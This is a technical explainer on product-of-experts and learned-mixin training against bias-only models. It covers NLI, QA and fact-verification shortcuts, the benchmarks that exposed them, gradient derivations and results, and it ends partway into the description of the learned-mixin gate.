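# Product-of-experts and learned-mixin training against a bias-only model

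## Dataset shortcuts and the tests that exposed them, 2017 to 2019

Text classifiers trained on labelled examples pick up any feature that helps predict the label, including features that have little to do with the task. A dataset bias, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Product-of-experts training and its learned-mixin variant are methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on a shortcut that its developers already know about. Both add a second model that takes only the shortcut as input and is used only during training.

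Researchers in natural language processing published these methods in 2019, after several papers had shown that high scores on popular language benchmarks came partly from shortcuts. The strongest model in those papers was BERT, which Google pretrained on a large body of text in 2018 and others then fine-tuned for one task at a time. These models are long out of date, but the evidence for the methods still comes largely from the same few datasets.

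### The tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier is given a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one new sentence for each label. In the example in their instructions, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one described puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction said the pets were on a couch.

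Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Their corpus, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The training pairs come from only five of the genres, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others.

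In extractive question answering, the model reads a passage and a question and marks the stretch of the passage that answers the question. The SQuAD dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. For a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks, one question is who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the answer is "John Elway". The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

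Fact verification resembles NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators rewrite Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims, which other annotators labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For example, a sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

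### What the training loss rewards

A classifier for any of these tasks ends in one score u_j per class j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_j = exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

The logarithm of p_j is the log-probability of class j. It is zero when p_j is 1 and falls without limit as p_j approaches zero. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the log-probability of the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

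Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to u_j is p_j minus one for the correct class and p_j for the others, so if the model already gets an example right with confidence, that example barely changes it. If a shortcut gets most examples right, training therefore does little to make the model learn anything harder. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) opens its case against NLI models with this point.

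### Three shortcuts

In SNLI and MNLI, word overlap between premise and hypothesis predicts entailment. Crowd workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, which is a quick way to write a sentence that must be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailed pairs with full overlap and 261 that were not entailed. Those 261 are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can handle those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

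Negation in the hypothesis signals contradiction. For example, a worker who was asked for a false sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues tested how well such wording predicts the label by training fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), where the same baseline gets about 35%. Negation accounts for only part of this. Purpose clauses point to neutral and generic words such as "animal" point to entailment, but no single word is very frequent.

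FEVER has the same weakness, even though Thorne and colleagues anticipated it and designed their annotation screen to highlight altered claims containing "not", to discourage lazy negations. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a training claim containing "did not" has an 83% chance of being Refuted, and reported that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, where chance is 33.3%. Some of that could come from facts BERT may have learned in pretraining. But a weaker claim-only classifier still scored 54.1% with random word vectors, against 57.3% with pretrained ones, so most of the signal seems to lie in the phrasing. Evidence still improves accuracy. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with evidence.

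The third shortcut, found in question answering, is to look for the answer in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. This usually works on ordinary Wikipedia passages, so the shortcut is hard to detect until someone adds a second sentence with the same words and the wrong answer.

### How the test sets break them

An ordinary test set is in-distribution, meaning that it was produced by the same process as the training data. It cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. The tests below are out-of-distribution, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label as it did in training. Most training examples that show the shortcut are bias-aligned, which means the shortcut points to the correct label. The tests contain many bias-conflicting examples, where it points to a wrong label.

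HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, targets word overlap in three forms:

| Heuristic | What a model would assume | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
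| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

For each of the three heuristics, HANS has five sentence templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it fails. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. If a model predicts either of those, the prediction counts as non-entailment.

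A model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50% on HANS, the same as random guessing, so an overall score near 50% can conceal a large difference in accuracy between the two labels. Four models with good MNLI scores were nearly always right on the entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on the rest. BERT did better than the others on some templates, with 39% on sentences that join two nouns with "and", but it scored 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge"). On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers' errors fell about equally on both labels. McCoy and colleagues attributed the models' failures mostly to the training data, since other researchers had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects when a task required it.

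Gururangan and colleagues made the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI by splitting the existing test sets. Examples that fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone were labelled "easy", and those it got wrong were labelled "hard". About a third of SNLI's test set and a little under half of MNLI's are hard. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) gives an example of the kind of pair that belongs in the hard subset: "I love dogs" does not contradict "I don't love cats", though the "don't" suggests that it does. The best of three NLI systems scored 93.4% on easy SNLI and 72.7% on hard SNLI. This gap measures reliance on shortcuts less cleanly than HANS does, because some of the pairs fastText gets wrong may just be difficult. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases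 in Corpora*, later made similar hard sets from MNLI's development data, which researchers could use without submitting to the online scoring system.

Adversarial SQuAD, from Jia and Liang's (2017) *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, adds a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. A program generates the sentence from the question. It first changes names, numbers and some other words, so that "ABC" might become "NBC" and "domestic" become "foreign". It then combines the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement, which crowd workers correct and check. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to a passage about the Super Bowl, a model changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

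Jia and Liang ran the two main versions, AddSent and AddOneSent, on 1,000 sampled questions. AddSent tries every approved sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that does the most damage, while AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random. Under AddSent, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models whose errors they analysed, 96.6% of the new mistakes were answers taken from the added sentence, which is very direct evidence for the third shortcut. Human F1 fell by only 3.4 points on AddOneSent.

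Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric, a test set for FEVER in which the claim alone does not predict the label. They started from a pair such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with evidence that calls him English, and wrote a second pair in which both sentences call him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim therefore appears once as Supported and once as Refuted, so a claim-only model can do no better than 50%. The set has 956 pairs from 239 originals and leaves out NotEnoughInfo. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary development pairs with the same two labels to 58.3% on FEVER-Symmetric. Because the set is small, one standard error at that accuracy is about 1.6 points, even before accounting for the links within each group of four pairs, so gaps of two or three points between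 methods on this test deserve little weight.

### Why the first remedies disappointed

A model can be trained on examples like those in the test, but the improvement may be limited to that test. Jia and Liang retrained one SQuAD model with AddSent-style sentences in its training passages, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the test passages and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and a particular set of fake answers.

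When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, most models did very well on HANS, and BERT also improved on an outside set of comparative sentences. But when they withheld some templates from the added data, BERT did well on certain withheld templates and scored 0% on another, which contained entailed sentences in the passive. Deleting easy training examples can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

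Other researchers tried to remove the shortcut from the model's internal representation. In adversarial removal, a second classifier tries to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis, and the encoder learns to make it fail. But the features behind a shortcut also carry meaning. A model that cannot detect "not" in a sentence cannot do inference, and as He and colleagues argue, the problem is the relation between the feature and the label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that the technique lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard subset, where it should have helped most.

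### Multiplying predictions

The methods of 2019 leave both the examples and the features in place and change how training combines two models' predictions. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, take their basic rule from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work on products of experts. An "expert" here is any model that outputs a probability distribution. To combine two experts p and b, multiply their probabilities class by class and divide by the total, so that the result sums to one again:

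p̂_j = p_j b_j / Σ_k p_k b_k

Suppose p gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and b gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The products are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.37, yields about 0.81, 0.08 and 0.11. Averaging would have given the first class only 0.55. Multiplication makes the combination more confident where the experts agree, and either expert can nearly rule out a class by giving it a probability near zero. An expert that spreads its probability evenly across the classes doesn't change the result.

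Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the same rule can be written as p̂ = softmax(log p + log b). Statisticians who combine forecasts use a weighted version, the logarithmic opinion pool, which multiplies each log-probability by a weight before adding them. The weights usually sum to one, whereas in Hinton's product each weight is one. A weight of zero removes an expert.

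## Product-of-experts training with a frozen bias-only model

Clark and colleagues turned this product into a training method by fixing one of the two experts, a small model that predicts the label from the shortcut alone. The other expert is the main model, which the developers want to make robust. Training minimizes the loss on the combined prediction p̂, so the main model does little to reduce that loss by relearning what the small model already predicts.

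### The procedure

The method has two stages, which come to four steps in practice:

1. Train the bias-only model. This is an ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy, whose input carries the shortcut and as little else as possible. For NLI, the input might be the hypothesis without the premise.
2. Freeze the bias-only model and run it on every training example to get its class probabilities b.
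3. Train the main model on the full input. For each example, compute p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), take the cross-entropy of p̂ on the correct label, and update only the main model.
4. Discard the bias-only model. At test time, use the main model's own prediction p.

Step 1 requires developers to already know the shortcut. Clark and colleagues assume that developers have no examples from the out-of-distribution test set, so developers must decide in advance which features will stop predicting the label.

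The bias-only model can be any predictor, and it doesn't have to hide part of the input. Word overlap can't be deleted from a pair of sentences, for example, but a linear classifier can take a few numbers that measure it, such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues score each sentence of the passage by its word overlap with the question.

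The bias-only model trains on the same examples as the main model, so Clark and colleagues advise guarding against overfitting. If the bias-only model memorised its training examples, b would be close to 1 on the correct label even where the shortcut did not help, and the main model would have little left to learn. They note that most bias-only models are too simple for this to be a problem.

### The independence argument

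Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that x_b, the part of an example that carries the shortcut, and x_r, everything else in the example, are conditionally independent given the label. This means that once the label is known, the shortcut gives no further information about the rest of the example. Among the contradictions in MNLI, for instance, a "not" in the hypothesis should be no more likely with one premise than with another.

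Let P stand for the true probabilities in the training data, and let ∝ mean "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". Then:

P(y | x) = P(y | x_b, x_r)

∝ P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y, x_r), by Bayes' rule

= P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y), by the independence assumption

∝ P(y | x_r) · P(y | x_b) / P(y), by Bayes' rule again

The bias-only model estimates P(y | x_b). If training makes the product of the two models match P(y | x), the main model's factor is P(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. The main model usually can't be trained directly on x_r because there is no way to remove the shortcut from the input. It therefore receives the whole example, and only the loss discourages it from using the shortcut.

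The last line of the derivation also divides by the class prior P(y), the overall frequency of each label. Clark and colleagues drop this factor in practice. The prior makes no difference on MNLI because its three labels are equally common. Their question-answering model picks a position in the passage, and a bias-only model can't easily learn a prior over positions. In visual question answering, where the model answers a question about an image, they wanted to remove the prior anyway.

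When classes are unequal, dropping the prior changes the result. If 80% of the labels were class 1 and neither expert had any other evidence, each would predict 0.8 and 0.2, and their normalized product would be 0.94 and 0.06. To avoid counting the prior twice, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, kept it as a separate factor alongside the two models. In the simpler 2019 method, b is fixed, so the main model has to correct for the double counting. It moves towards P(y | x_r) / P(y), the prediction it would make if all classes were equally common.

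That may be the better target. He et al. assume that the shortcut's relation to the label shifts between training and test, while P(x_r | y), the distribution of the rest of the example given the label, stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x_r) / P(y) is proportional to P(x_r | y). So if the independence assumption holds and b is accurate, the main model learns exactly the part of the relationship that carries over to new data. If the assumption fails, the main model can learn to compensate for the bias-only model's errors and then make errors when used alone, which is the problem the learned-mixin was designed to fix.

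### The gradient on the main model

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. Let u_j be the main model's score for class j, so that p = softmax(u). Since log p_j differs from u_j only by an amount that is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores such amounts, the combined prediction is softmax(u + log b). On an example with correct label y, the loss is

L = −u_y − log b_y + log Σ_k b_k exp(u_k)

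The first term has a slope of −1 with respect to the correct class's score. The second is a constant, because the bias-only model is frozen. The slope of the third with respect to u_j is b_j exp(u_j) divided by the sum, which is p̂_j. Altogether,

∂L/∂u_j = p̂_j − 1[j = y]

where 1[j = y] is one for the correct class and zero for the others. This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with p̂ in place of p.

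Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3, while the bias-only model predicts b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A uniform expert leaves a product unchanged, so p̂ = b, and the gradients on the three scores are:

| Correct label | Cross-entropy | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (bias-aligned) | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 | −0.10, +0.05, +0.05 |
| Class 2 (bias-conflicting) | +0.33, −0.67, +0.33 | +0.90, −0.95, +0.05 |

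Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a negative number means training raises the score. The gradient on the correct score is the same size for both examples under cross-entropy, but under the product it is 9.5 times as large for the bias-conflicting example as for the bias-aligned one.

The bias-aligned example still contributes a gradient 15% as large as it would under cross-entropy, and this gradient vanishes only as p̂ reaches 1 on the correct label. A correct classification by the bias-only model isn't enough to make it vanish, since here that model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, although Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the extreme case as one where the bias-only model classifies the example correctly. When the bias-only model has no useful information, it outputs a uniform b, and the gradient is exactly that of cross-entropy.

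### How training removes a learned shortcut

Smaller updates on bias-aligned examples would slow the learning of a shortcut but not by themselves undo it. Suppose that, among all examples where the shortcut points to class 1, that class is correct 90% of the time and the other two classes 5% each. The average gradient over these examples is then p̂ minus (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

If the main model starts out uniform, p̂ equals b and the average gradient is zero. Out of every hundred examples, ninety raise the class 1 score with a gradient of magnitude 0.10 and ten lower it with a gradient of magnitude 0.90, so the two effects cancel. Under plain cross-entropy, the average gradient on class 1 would be 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57, which would push the model strongly towards the shortcut.

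Suppose the main model has learned the shortcut, so that p is also (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The products are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum gives p̂ = 0.994 for class 1. The shortcut is right only 90% of the time, so the combination is overconfident. The average gradient is now 0.994 − 0.9 = +0.094 on class 1 and −0.047 on each of the other classes. Training lowers the class 1 score and raises the others until p is again uniform given the shortcut alone. Cross-entropy on p alone would not push the scores this way, because (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) already matches the observed frequencies.

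Almost all of this correction comes from the bias-conflicting examples. Each one pushes the class 1 score down with a gradient of magnitude 0.994, while each bias-aligned example pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude 0.006. A training set with very few bias-conflicting examples therefore provides very little signal for this correction.

He and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the loss, apart from a constant, into the main model's ordinary cross-entropy plus log Σ_k b_k p_k. The sum measures how much p and b put their probability on the same classes. It is 0.815 when p copies b in the example above and 0.333 when p is uniform, so the second term penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model. Cross-entropy nearly cancels this penalty on a bias-aligned example but reinforces it on a bias-conflicting one.

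### The best possible main model

The point at which training would settle, given unlimited data and a flexible enough main model, follows from a basic property of cross-entropy. For a given input x, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true distribution P(y | x). The loss here applies to the combined prediction, so the optimum is p̂ = P(y | x). Since p̂ is proportional to p times b, the main model must satisfy

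p ∝ P(y | x) / b

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) start their analysis from this result in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. If b equals P(y | x_b) and the independence assumption holds, the division removes the shortcut's contribution and leaves the prediction from the other features, apart from the class prior. If b is inaccurate, the division removes too little of the shortcut's contribution or too much. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the learned-mixin doesn't share this optimum, because its gate can change how much of b the combination uses.

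For example, suppose the shortcut gives b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the rest of the sentence gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the three classes are equally common. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling gives P(y | x) = (0.67, 0.30, 0.04), so a well-trained baseline predicts class 1. The main model at its optimum outputs P(y | x) divided by b and rescaled, which is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so it predicts class 2.

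On data like the training data, the baseline's answer is better, because class 1 is correct two times out of three. A main model that has learned its target perfectly will get most of these examples wrong on an in-distribution test. The objective itself therefore causes some loss of in-distribution accuracy, even without practical problems in training.

Later work reaches the same formula from a different goal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, sort examples into groups by label and the value of the misleading attribute. In one of their image datasets, the groups are waterbirds and landbirds, each on a water or a land background. They then look for the classifier with the highest average accuracy when every group counts equally.

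Their answer is to divide P(y | x) by P(y, a), the frequency of the group with label y and the example's attribute value a. This equals P(y | a) times P(a), and P(a) is the same for every class, so dividing by P(y, a) gives the same result as dividing by an accurate b. The argument assumes that each example has exactly one attribute value, but it doesn't assume conditional independence. Its guarantee is narrower, though, because the classifier is the best one for test data in which the group sizes have changed but the examples within each group still look as they did in training.

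Liu and colleagues also rewrite their loss in terms of margins, and the same algebra applies to the product of experts:

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(u_j − u_y + log(b_j / b_y)))

When the bias-only model predicts b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it favors class 1 over each other class by log(0.9 / 0.05) = 2.89. If the correct label is class 2, the shortcut is wrong, and the main model has to score class 2 higher than class 1 by 2.89 for the combined prediction to rank them equally. On a bias-aligned example, the main model can score class 1 up to 2.89 lower than the other classes without the combined prediction preferring them.

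### Fitting the residual

He et al. developed the same objective at about the same time and called it DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". In statistics, a residual is what remains of the target after subtracting a first model's prediction, and a second model can be fitted to it. DRiFt uses the bias-only model as the first model, training and then freezing it. It then trains the main model so that the sum of the two models' scores predicts the label. At test time it uses the main model alone.

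Clark and colleagues add log-probabilities, while DRiFt adds raw scores. Both sums give the same p̂ after the softmax, and therefore the same loss, because a model's scores and its log-probabilities differ only by an amount that is the same for every class.

In the residual view, the main model has little left to learn from an example on which the bias-only model already has a low loss. He and colleagues found that main models converged slowly when trained this way, as one would expect if most examples produce small gradients. They doubled BERT's training from four passes over the data to eight, and trained their two smaller main models for 80 passes instead of 30.

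They also warn that good performance on a limited input is not always due to a shortcut. One of their bias-only models adds up the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. This model can't represent the exact meaning of a sentence, but it captures something about which meanings are possible. Training the main model against it discards some of that legitimate information along with the shortcut.

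### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use the product of experts without the separate first stage. Their bias-only model is a branch added to the main model, and they train the two together. The branch learns from its own cross-entropy loss, while the main model learns from the loss on p̂. After training, they remove the branch.

In this arrangement the two models may share a component, such as the encoder that turns a sentence into a vector. If the bias-only loss could change the encoder, the encoder would learn to represent the shortcut as clearly as possible, and the main model would inherit that representation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore block the gradient of the bias-only loss from reaching the shared parameters, so it updates only the bias-only branch's own parameters.

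They consider training in a single run more convenient. Early in such a run, the untrained branch outputs nearly uniform probabilities, so the main model's updates are close to those of ordinary cross-entropy, and the main model may begin to learn the shortcut. As the branch improves, the mechanism described above should make the main model unlearn it. With a frozen bias-only model, b is at full strength from the first update.

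The same paper extends the product to several known shortcuts by multiplying in one bias-only model for each, so that p̂ is proportional to b₁ · b₂ · … · p. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used separate models instead of a single classifier on all the shortcut features to avoid learning relations between those features. The product assumes that the shortcuts are separate sources of evidence. Suppose there are three classes, and two bias-only models rely on the same cue, each giving class 1 a probability of 0.9 and splitting the rest evenly. Their product gives class 1 a probability of 0.994, and the main model would have to give class 1 a low probability to bring the combined prediction back to 0.9.

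*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), a related method for visual question answering, also trains both parts together but combines them differently. It addresses the problem that a model can answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana without looking at the image. A model given only the question answers about 44% of a standard test set correctly. RUBi adds such a question-only branch, applies a sigmoid function to its outputs to get a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers.

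This mask raises or lowers the loss much as b does. In the paper's illustration, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 on a yellow banana and rises from 0.69 to 1.20 on a green one. On VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own model from 38.5% to 47.1%.

Gradient blocking is less complete than in the end-to-end product of experts. The question-only branch's own loss does not reach the question encoder, but the main loss updates everything, including the network that produces the mask. The mask also lacks the product's probabilistic interpretation, because it multiplies raw scores, which can be negative. A mask of 0.1 turns a score of 4 into 0.4, which makes the answer less likely, but turns a score of −4 into −0.4, which makes it more likely.

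### Weighting whole examples instead

Reweighting, the usual comparison method in these papers, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced debiased focal loss, which raises that factor to a power γ, normally 2.

Both methods train the main model on its own prediction p and use b only to weight each example's loss. Their optima also differ from the product's. For example, if the shortcut is the only evidence, so that P(y | x) and b are both (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the product of experts leads to a uniform p. With reweighting, the best p is about (0.49, 0.26, 0.26), which keeps part of the shortcut. With debiased focal loss at γ = 2, it is about (0.09, 0.45, 0.45), which reverses the shortcut. Dividing each example's loss by b_y would give the same optimum as the product, as Xiong and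 colleagues note, but neither method does that.

A weight also cannot represent partial information about the label. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly ruled out one class but didn't help choose between the other two. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

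On test data with random tokens, the baseline scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and the product of experts 77.3%. A model trained with random tokens, which had no shortcut to learn, scored 78.9%. The product of experts recovered most of the difference between the baseline and this model because it adjusts each class's score separately.

Some papers use the name "product of experts" for methods that reweight training examples, which can make results hard to compare. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, credits the method to Clark and colleagues but divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, defined as the highest probability the model gives to any class. An example on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong therefore gets the same low weight as one on which it is confidently right. In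 a real product of experts, the confidently wrong example would have the largest gradient.

### A test with a planted shortcut

Natural shortcuts are hard to measure exactly, so He et al. added an artificial one to SNLI. They prefixed every hypothesis with a label and the word "and", as in "contradiction and". In the training data, the prefixed label was correct with a probability they called the cheating rate, and random otherwise. In the test data it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

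DRiFt used only rough knowledge of the shortcut. The bias-only model was a BERT classifier that took the whole hypothesis as input, as if the developers knew that something in the hypothesis was misleading but not what. The main models were BERT and two older NLI systems.

The baselines' accuracy held up at low cheating rates but fell quickly once the rate passed 0.6. At a rate of 0.9, it was about 20 points lower than with clean training data, though BERT was slightly more robust than the others. Models trained with DRiFt lost at most about 5 points. Because He and colleagues chose the shortcut and controlled its strength, the baselines' drop can only come from the planted word, which makes this a cleaner test of the mechanism than any natural dataset. The test is also easy in one respect, because a bias-only model can easily learn to use a single word at a fixed position.

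DRiFt scored lower than the baseline when there was little or no cheating. He et al. explain that a hypothesis-only model also learns features that are not misleading, which the main model then fails to learn fully. To separate this effect from that of the planted word, they considered an ideal bias-only model that predicts the correct label with certainty on every example where the word gives it away, and assigns equal probability to all labels on every other example. The cheating examples would then have zero gradient and the rest would have the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, so training would be equivalent to deleting the cheating examples.

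This ideal version beat the baseline at every cheating rate, though it too lost accuracy at high rates because few examples remained. No real bias-only model could reach this upper bound from the planted word alone, because a random label looks the same as a correct one.

At a cheating rate of 1, every method does no better than guessing on the test set. Nothing in training pushes the baseline to learn the real task instead of relying on a word that is always right. With DRiFt, the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly, so p̂ is already 1 on the correct label and the main model receives no gradient. The formula for the optimum is also undefined for every wrong class, because it divides P(y | x) by b and both are zero. Liu and colleagues state the same limit for their method. If a misleading attribute goes with the label in every training example, nothing in the data can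 separate the two, and developers would need to collect new examples or alter existing ones.

### The cost in training data

Clark and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. When the combined prediction is already mostly right on an example, the main model gets little training signal from it. Bias-aligned examples, which are the majority in many datasets, including SNLI, are therefore largely lost as training data.

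Most of those examples also contain real evidence. For instance, a model could learn something about selling and money from the contradiction about the woman selling bamboo sticks. But if the bias-only model is confident because of the "not" in the hypothesis, the main model gets only a small update from the pair.

DRiFt lowers accuracy on the ordinary test less than deleting the bias-aligned examples does. He and colleagues compared it with a version that removes every example the bias-only model classifies correctly and trains on the rest. With the hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 90.8% to 71.2% after removal, but only to 89.8% with DRiFt. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain all of the larger fall, because the shortcut always points to a wrong label in the remaining examples, and a model can learn that too. Still, the comparison suggests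 that the small gradients left on bias-aligned examples are worth keeping.

*Guide the Learner* (2023), a later paper on the same method, attributes the problem to how the product identifies biased examples. The main model may not use the shortcut on an example just because the bias-only model answers it correctly. The product depends only on the two models' outputs, so it can't tell whether the main model would use the shortcut. The paper's proposed method also compares attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction.

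Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that stops the main model from using the shortcut but still requires it to solve the bias-aligned examples some other way. They suspect this would mean controlling how the model reaches its answer on each example, which a loss computed only from output probabilities cannot do.

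## The learned-mixin gate and its entropy penalty

Product-of-experts training applies the bias-only model at full strength to every example. Clark and colleagues found that this creates a new error when the shortcut is more reliable on some examples than on others and the main model can tell which examples those are. Their learned-mixin therefore adds a gate, a non-negative number g(x) that sets how much weight the bias-only model gets for example x.

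### Three planted shortcuts

Clark and colleagues demonstrated the error on three altered versions of MNLI, each with a token added to the start of every hypothesis. The bias-only model predicts the label from this token alone. The main model is a recurrent network that compares the words of the two sentences. The added token is random in the out-of-distribution test sets and follows the training pattern in the in-distribution test sets.

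In the Indicator set, the first token indicates the correct label 80% of the time. In the Excluder set, described in the previous section, the token nearly rules out one class.

The Dependent set breaks the independence assumption. In 80% of its training examples, the first token gives the correct label 90% of the time, and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The last token therefore shows whether the first is informative. The main model receives both tokens, but the bias-only model receives only the first.

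The first three columns below give accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests:

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent | Dependent, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 | 87.90 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 | 85.50 |
| Product of experts | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 | 84.98 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 | 77.70 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 | 76.65 |
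| Unbiased training (random tokens) | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 | 78.86 |

On Indicator and Excluder, the gate makes almost no difference. On Dependent, it raises accuracy from 71.85% to 75.75%, which closes more than half of the gap between the product of experts and unbiased training.

### Over-compensation

The training frequencies explain the product's weakness on Dependent. Over the whole training set, the first token matches the correct label about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3). When the token indicates class 1, an accurate bias-only model therefore outputs about b = (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). The 0.79 is too low for hypotheses that end in "0", where the token is correct 90% of the time, and far too high for those that end in "1", where it is correct one third of the time.

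On a hypothesis that ends in "1", the best combined prediction ignores the first token. Because b still favors class 1, the main model must lower its own score for class 1 enough to cancel b's effect. With no other evidence, the optimum P(y | x) / b from the previous section gives class 1 a probability of about 0.06 and each other class about 0.47.

This does no harm during training, but at test time the main model runs alone, so its adjustment no longer cancels anything. Clark and colleagues found that on these examples the main model gave the class indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%, where 33% would be neutral. This is well above 6%, presumably because real sentence pairs contain other evidence about the label.

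The same arithmetic predicts the opposite error on hypotheses that end in "0". There b is underconfident, so the main model compensates by giving the named class a probability of about 0.55 when it has no other evidence. This would help explain why the product of experts still scored 13 points higher on Dependent when the test data kept the shortcut.

### How the gate works

The learned-mixin multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by the gate before adding them:

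p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

g(x) = softplus(v · h), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

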